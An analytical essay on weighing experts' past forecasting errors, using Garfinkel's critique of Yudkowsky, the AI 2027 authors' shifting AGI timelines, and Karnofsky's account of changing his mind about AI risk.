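Hinton made his prediction about radiologists ten years ago, and critics still hold it against him. How long an error should count against an expert depends on whether the expert still reasons in the way that led to it. The error's age alone doesn't show this, because people can keep the same habits for decades or change them within a year. AI researchers have argued about this at length in the case of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has made forecasts about new technology since the 1990s.

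### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying publicly that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) was partly a response to the alarm this caused. Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky had probably thought about the subject for longer than anyone else, but argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had spent a long time on the question. Garfinkel's own estimate of the risk this century was a few percent.

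Garfinkel's evidence was a list of old forecasts. Until at least 1999, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, which would let people build things atom by atom, to arrive suddenly and cause human extinction by default. He guessed this would happen "no later than 2010". In 2001, he apparently believed his small team could build an AI that would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel considers both forecasts fairly clear failures.

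Garfinkel considers a forecast from 2008 more disputable. In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a "brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team has a few deep insights and, with little computing power, writes a program that can improve its own code. When Hanson asked about economic growth of twenty orders of magnitude in a week, Yudkowsky thought this didn't sound right, except perhaps at the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology. Garfinkel thinks the next decade was evidence against this picture, because progress in AI took enormous amounts of computing power and data.

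Garfinkel takes the 2008 forecast to mean that AI would have very little effect on the world before the breakthrough. That part now looks wrong. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a single programming tool, Anthropic's Claude Code, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026. But a sudden leap could still come later, so the rest of the forecast could still prove right.

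Garfinkel also lists arguments that he thinks Yudkowsky trusted too much. Yudkowsky recalls that in the early 2010s he put the chance of catastrophe at around 50%. Garfinkel thinks the case for it still had important gaps at that time. These examples count against Yudkowsky only if Garfinkel is right about the arguments, so they are weaker evidence than a prediction whose date has passed.

Garfinkel warned that he had cherry-picked the examples on his list and that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He also noted that Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he finished the essay on nanotechnology. Garfinkel had not fully read every work he discussed, and he thought there was about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something. He kept the nanotechnology forecast because it closely resembled Yudkowsky's current one. In both, Yudkowsky was far more confident than most people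 that a new technology would soon kill everyone.

### What Yudkowsky has disowned

Yudkowsky has disavowed all his work from before 2003. He also wrote a series of posts about his mistakes in those years. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, by Yudkowsky and Ruby, lists titles such as "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth". Garfinkel objects that the posts, as he remembers them, explain why Yudkowsky took so long to worry about AI and why his plans to build one ignored the difficulty of giving it safe goals, but not why he was so confident about the dates or why he thought a handful of people could build one.

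One commenter replied that Yudkowsky had openly admitted dozens of times that his early predictions were wrong. Yudkowsky also credits E. T. Jaynes's book on probability with teaching him to treat probability theory as binding rules instead of a set of clever tools, which ought to help with overconfidence. But a person can follow the rules of probability and still start from a badly overconfident estimate, and can disown everything from a certain period without identifying which habits caused the errors.

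### Replies to Garfinkel

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, which he called "the price of entry". He argued that people without such a record have mostly avoided making big claims, often because they lacked the early insights. Ngo thought it more telling that many people who study the question had moved towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. This is an appeal to asymmetric migration, and as usual its strength depends on whether those people judged the arguments independently or followed one another.

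Garfinkel answered that an unusually innovative thinker may still assign unreliable probabilities to his ideas. Ngo also considers Yudkowsky overconfident, but he would correct for that and then take Yudkowsky's general outlook very seriously. Another commenter, who thought Yudkowsky had been the best person to listen to on AI between about 2004 and 2014, recommended moving towards his estimates without adopting them.

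Ngo and another researcher, Rohin Shah, then disagreed about how much the exact probabilities matter. Shah took Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk from AI to be about 99.99%, a figure he had heard only second-hand. At that level of risk, preventing a pandemic that could wipe out humanity helps in only one future in 10,000, because AI kills everyone in the others. If the risk from AI is below 50%, the same work keeps more than half its value. Ngo thought people should divide their resources among several outlooks, which makes the result less sensitive to any one number. Shah replied that someone still has to decide how large a share each outlook gets.

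The one-sided selection of examples is a more serious problem. Suppose a thinker makes 200 bold claims. If 70% are right, a critic has 60 errors to choose from, and if 50% are right, 100. The critic can find six bad errors in either case, so a list of six reveals almost nothing about the thinker's overall accuracy. It can still show that the thinker is capable of a kind of error that most people never make. Garfinkel gave this reply to the objection that anyone's youthful writing contains something foolish. Very few people in their early twenties conclude that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and devote years to an organization meant to prevent it.

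After the discussion, Garfinkel published a long list of second thoughts. He conceded that he had not supported his main conclusion well, because he had never weighed Yudkowsky's errors against Yudkowsky's long study of the subject. He would now either defend the conclusion properly or present the post only as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability, and he would add warnings to one example or drop it. He explained that reading old papers and mailing lists had given him the impression that a dramatic, overconfident belief guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career, and that he had then picked the examples that first came to mind. He still thought that the record suggested a bias towards dramatic predictions, and that being the first to take an idea seriously doesn't make someone the best judge of how likely it is.

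A later essay, *The problem of graceful deference*, calls Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on AI's danger to humanity's survival, but suggests that people who deferred to him put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build such AI. On this view, people could trust Yudkowsky about the danger and still be wrong to follow him on what to do about it.

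### A rule for old errors

Garfinkel and his critics disagree about whether Yudkowsky has corrected what went wrong. To see why this matters, suppose an expert has made 100 claims. Sound reasoning produced 80 of them, of which 64 (80%) are right. A faulty habit produced the other 20, of which only 8 (40%) are right. In total, 72 of the claims are right.

If a listener learns from an error that the expert has a faulty habit, but doesn't know what the habit is, the listener should give every claim a 72% chance of being right. If the expert identifies the habit exactly, the listener can tell which claims came from it and treat them differently. If the expert also replaces the habit with sound reasoning, new claims should be right 80% of the time.

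| What the expert has done | Old claims from sound reasoning | Old claims from the faulty habit | New claims, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted an error without explaining it | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Identified the habit but kept it | 80% | 40% | 72% |
| Identified the habit and replaced it | 80% | 40% | 80% |

A good diagnosis of the earlier error therefore gives readers reason to trust most of the expert's old claims more and a few much less. It doesn't make new claims more accurate on average unless the expert also changes the method.

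Listeners can't be sure that the diagnosis is right or that the new method works. Let r be the chance that both are true. Then, if a failed repair does no harm,

expected accuracy of new claims = 72% + r × 8 percentage points.

If the listener gives the diagnosis a 70% chance of being right, and the new method a 70% chance of working if the diagnosis is right, then r is 49%. Expected accuracy is about 76%, so the old error still lowers it by about half of the original eight points. An old error therefore reduces expected accuracy less the more precisely the expert has identified its cause and changed the method that produced it.

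An exact diagnosis is also easier to check because the listener knows which later claims to watch. Suppose r, the probability that the repair worked, starts at 50%, and the expert makes new claims on the kind of question where the old habit caused errors. Those claims will be right 80% of the time if the repair worked and 40% of the time if it failed. Two correct claims would raise r to 80%, while a wrong first claim would lower it to 25%.

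An expert who diagnoses the habit behind a mistake usually has to give up, or at least recheck, other claims that relied on it. An excuse leaves the expert's method and all their other claims as they were. For example, many of the experts Tetlock studied said after a failed forecast that the event had nearly happened.

On this rule, some of Yudkowsky's early errors should count more than others. He once planned to build an AI without allowing for the difficulty of making it safe, but he has since explained that mistake in detail and devoted his career to the difficulty, so a listener can now almost ignore the mistake. It is less clear that he has diagnosed his overconfidence about dates and about what small teams could achieve. The 2008 forecast came five years after his change of outlook and again involved a small team making a sudden breakthrough, which suggests he had not corrected that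 overconfidence. The nanotechnology forecast is therefore still a reason to discount the probability he gives to extinction, but a much weaker reason to doubt his arguments about why advanced AI would be hard to control, because other people can examine those arguments.

### Forecasts that moved in both directions

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster, left a far more detailed record. In April 2025 they and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people within a few years. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their past forecasts for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table gives each man's median forecast at several points, the date by which he thought AGI had a 50% chance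 of arriving.

| Time of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| End of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The last row subtracts a year and a half because Kokotajlo and Lifland say both their medians moved earlier by that much in April 2026. They also brought forward their forecasts for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

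Kokotajlo's move from 2070 to about 2030 may not show much overconfidence, despite how large it looks. The 2070 figure is a later reconstruction from a 2018 forecast in which he gave machines a 30% chance of matching human intelligence by 2040. If he now puts that chance at 80%, a calibrated forecaster could make such a change up to 38% of the time. Lifland gave transformative AI a little more than a 10% chance by 2036 when he was asked to think about it in 2021, and he now gives AGI at least an even chance by then. If the two terms mean roughly the same thing, a calibrated forecaster should make that change only about one time in five.

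From 2021 to April 2025, Lifland's median forecast moved earlier five times in a row. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction only one time in 16. This suggests that he was taking in the evidence too slowly, the warning sign Carlsmith describes. Since then his forecast has moved later and then earlier, as one would expect if his next change were hard to predict.

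Lifland explains some of these moves much better than others. He says that in 2021 he assumed people who worked on AI safety were biased towards early dates, and that in 2022 he found he had badly underestimated AI's progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. But he forgets exactly why his median moved to 2038, and he thinks its later move to 2035 came at least partly from spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. He deserves credit for admitting this, but a listener who already knew those people's opinions should not count that move as new evidence.

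### How critics and the press reacted

An outside critic found several mistakes in the model behind *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and Lifland promised to fix most of them and paid the critic $500, though they still thought superhuman AI programmers by 2027 were a serious possibility. The critic rejected much of their method but praised their openness to criticism. In July 2025, Lifland's median forecast for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. A listener can trace errors like these to particular parts of a calculation and check whether the new version still contains them.

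Newspapers paid more attention to the dates. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity, and the Independent, the Daily Mirror and Inc also ran stories. The AI Futures Project complained that several of these articles implied its forecasters had once been confident about 2027. It said the articles also compared an old most likely year with a new median, and attributed forecasts to Kokotajlo that came from Lifland's settings on the project's website.

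The most likely year and the median can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 12% in 2028, 8% in 2029, and smaller chances in every year after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the total chance reaches 50%, which marks the median, only at the end of 2029. A reporter who compared the first date with the second would announce a delay of more than two years, even though the forecast had not changed.

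The newspapers were right that Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later. His median moved substantially, from 2028 to the end of 2030, in nine months. The project admits that it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year. But careful readers could have known from the start that 2027 was not a firm prediction. Lifland told the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time they published it, his median was 2028, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

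In April, the forecasters moved their dates earlier, and the technology site gentic.news reported the new dates and the forecasters' explanation in *AI-2027 Authors Accelerate AGI Timelines, Citing Rapid Progress in Agentic Coding*. Someone who had read only the January headlines would have thought Kokotajlo was backing away from his warnings, but by April he had reversed about three fifths of the change they reported.

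The April update gives specific reasons. Many concern the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete, which METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The forecasters had estimated that this length was doubling every 5.5 months. After looking at METR's revised data and several new models, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate to 4 months and Lifland his to 4.5.

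Kokotajlo also relied on his own impression of one model. He had thought that an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut this to one year. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, it takes a little over six months to grow from one year to three, so on a simple extrapolation this judgement accounts for about a third of his shift. This part of the shift looks most like an overreaction to a striking demonstration. However, Lifland's forecast moved about as far, and the update doesn't mention any such change to his requirement, so the other evidence may have been enough to justify a shift of that size.

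Some of their reasoning remains hard to check. When asked why he and Kokotajlo still disagreed, Lifland replied on the AI Futures Project's site that the biggest difference outside the model was probably intuition, or "vibes". A commenter on the LessWrong version of the April update called the numbers reasonable and placed himself between the two men, then looked more closely at his own figures and decided he was nearer to Lifland. Publishing numbers lets people notice when the intuition behind a forecast changes.

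The forecasters published another update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), with a revised model and more evidence. Their dates moved only slightly earlier. This is mildly reassuring, because a forecast that depended heavily on a flaw in the old method would probably have shifted more. However, the same people built both models and knew what the old one predicted.

Nobody can yet score their dates for AGI, but in 2021 Kokotajlo published a forecast of how AI would develop up to 2026, which Astral Codex Ten calls remarkably accurate. It got some dates wrong. American restrictions on chip exports to China began in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, and AI beat people at the game Diplomacy in 2022 rather than 2025. The blog's author helped to write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge, but readers can check the old forecast against events for themselves. Following Goldman's advice,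 a listener should give this track record more weight than the number of times Kokotajlo's median has moved.

### Karnofsky's account of his own mistake

In a footnote to his second thoughts, Garfinkel discusses Holden Karnofsky, who helped found the charity evaluator GiveWell and later the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had publicly dismissed the case for worrying about AI, then came to accept it and wrote an analysis of why he had been slow. Garfinkel thinks this counts in favour of Karnofsky's future judgement. It is also evidence that Karnofsky is open-minded. A pioneer like Yudkowsky has had less opportunity to provide such evidence because he held the view early.

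In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016), Karnofsky writes that he first heard the arguments about AI risk in 2007 and felt unqualified to judge them. He was most struck that almost nobody with relevant expertise endorsed them. He assumed that every important subject has a community of experts, and that the experts on this one must have strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to publish.

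By 2012 Karnofsky thought he had found the missing counterargument. Yudkowsky's institute expected advanced AI to act as an agent that pursues goals, whereas Karnofsky thought people could build it as a tool that only answers questions. He made this point in a long published critique of the institute.

Three things then happened that he had not expected. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he learned that many AI researchers had little interest in the subject and no particular reasons for dismissing it. In 2014 Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made much the same case as the institute. Karnofsky says he would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it, but it received a lot of favourable attention, and the prominent researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem. None of the researchers whose reactions he saw used the argument about tools and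 agents. Finally, reports from a conference in early 2015 convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

He concluded that no established field had the expertise he had been looking for. He is now less inclined to treat a lack of expert endorsement as evidence against an argument. He is also more willing to investigate ideas that sound strange, though he still refuses to act on them without a thorough investigation.

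This nearly satisfies the rule. Karnofsky identified one faulty inference, that the experts' silence meant good counterarguments existed, and described the observations that refuted it. Listeners can also use his diagnosis to decide which of his other opinions to doubt, namely those in which he rejected an unusual idea mainly because no expert supported it. The diagnosis was later tested, loosely, in 2023, when Hinton and Bengio turned their attention to the danger and neither dismissed it with a decisive objection, though LeCun remained unconvinced.

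The new method might also have faults. Someone who used to reject strange ideas too quickly may start to accept them too easily, and the formula for r leaves out this harm. Karnofsky bases his support for the new method largely on his reading of history. He was surprised by how often thinkers such as Jeremy Bentham had reached prescient conclusions mostly by reasoning, and by how rarely he found famous scientists who had been badly wrong outside their own fields. If he is right about the scientists, accuracy carries over between subjects more than Ballantyne's work suggests. But he was relying on impressions and admits that he didn't keep good records, and people remember Bentham partly because so many of his ideas succeeded.

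In the same period, Karnofsky also came to think more highly of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and of projects whose results are hard to measure. In the shorter *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he says that these changes and his change of view about AI influenced one another. The movement impressed him more because it had noticed the danger from AI early, and he gave the arguments about AI more weight because they came from the movement. A listener should therefore treat the three changes as one large shift in outlook, not as three separate demonstrations that he follows the evidence.

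He also asks whether he was "mistaken", by which he means roughly that he could easily have changed his mind sooner, or that he held out because of stubbornness, a wish to avoid low-status people or a plain logical error. He doesn't think he was, but says he knows of no good way to check. If he is right, his earlier scepticism was a reasonable response to what he knew, and it should hardly count against him. A less generous reader could say he might have asked AI researchers in 2008 for their reasons instead of assuming they had some.

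Karnofsky finds his change of mind about hard-to-measure projects the most difficult to trace, because so many kinds of evidence affected it. A listener who applied the rule mechanically would give him less credit for that honest, untidy account than for a neat story with a single cause. Experts who write well can always produce a neat story afterward. That story deserves extra trust only if they also act on it, by rechecking their other conclusions and handling the next unfamiliar argument differently.
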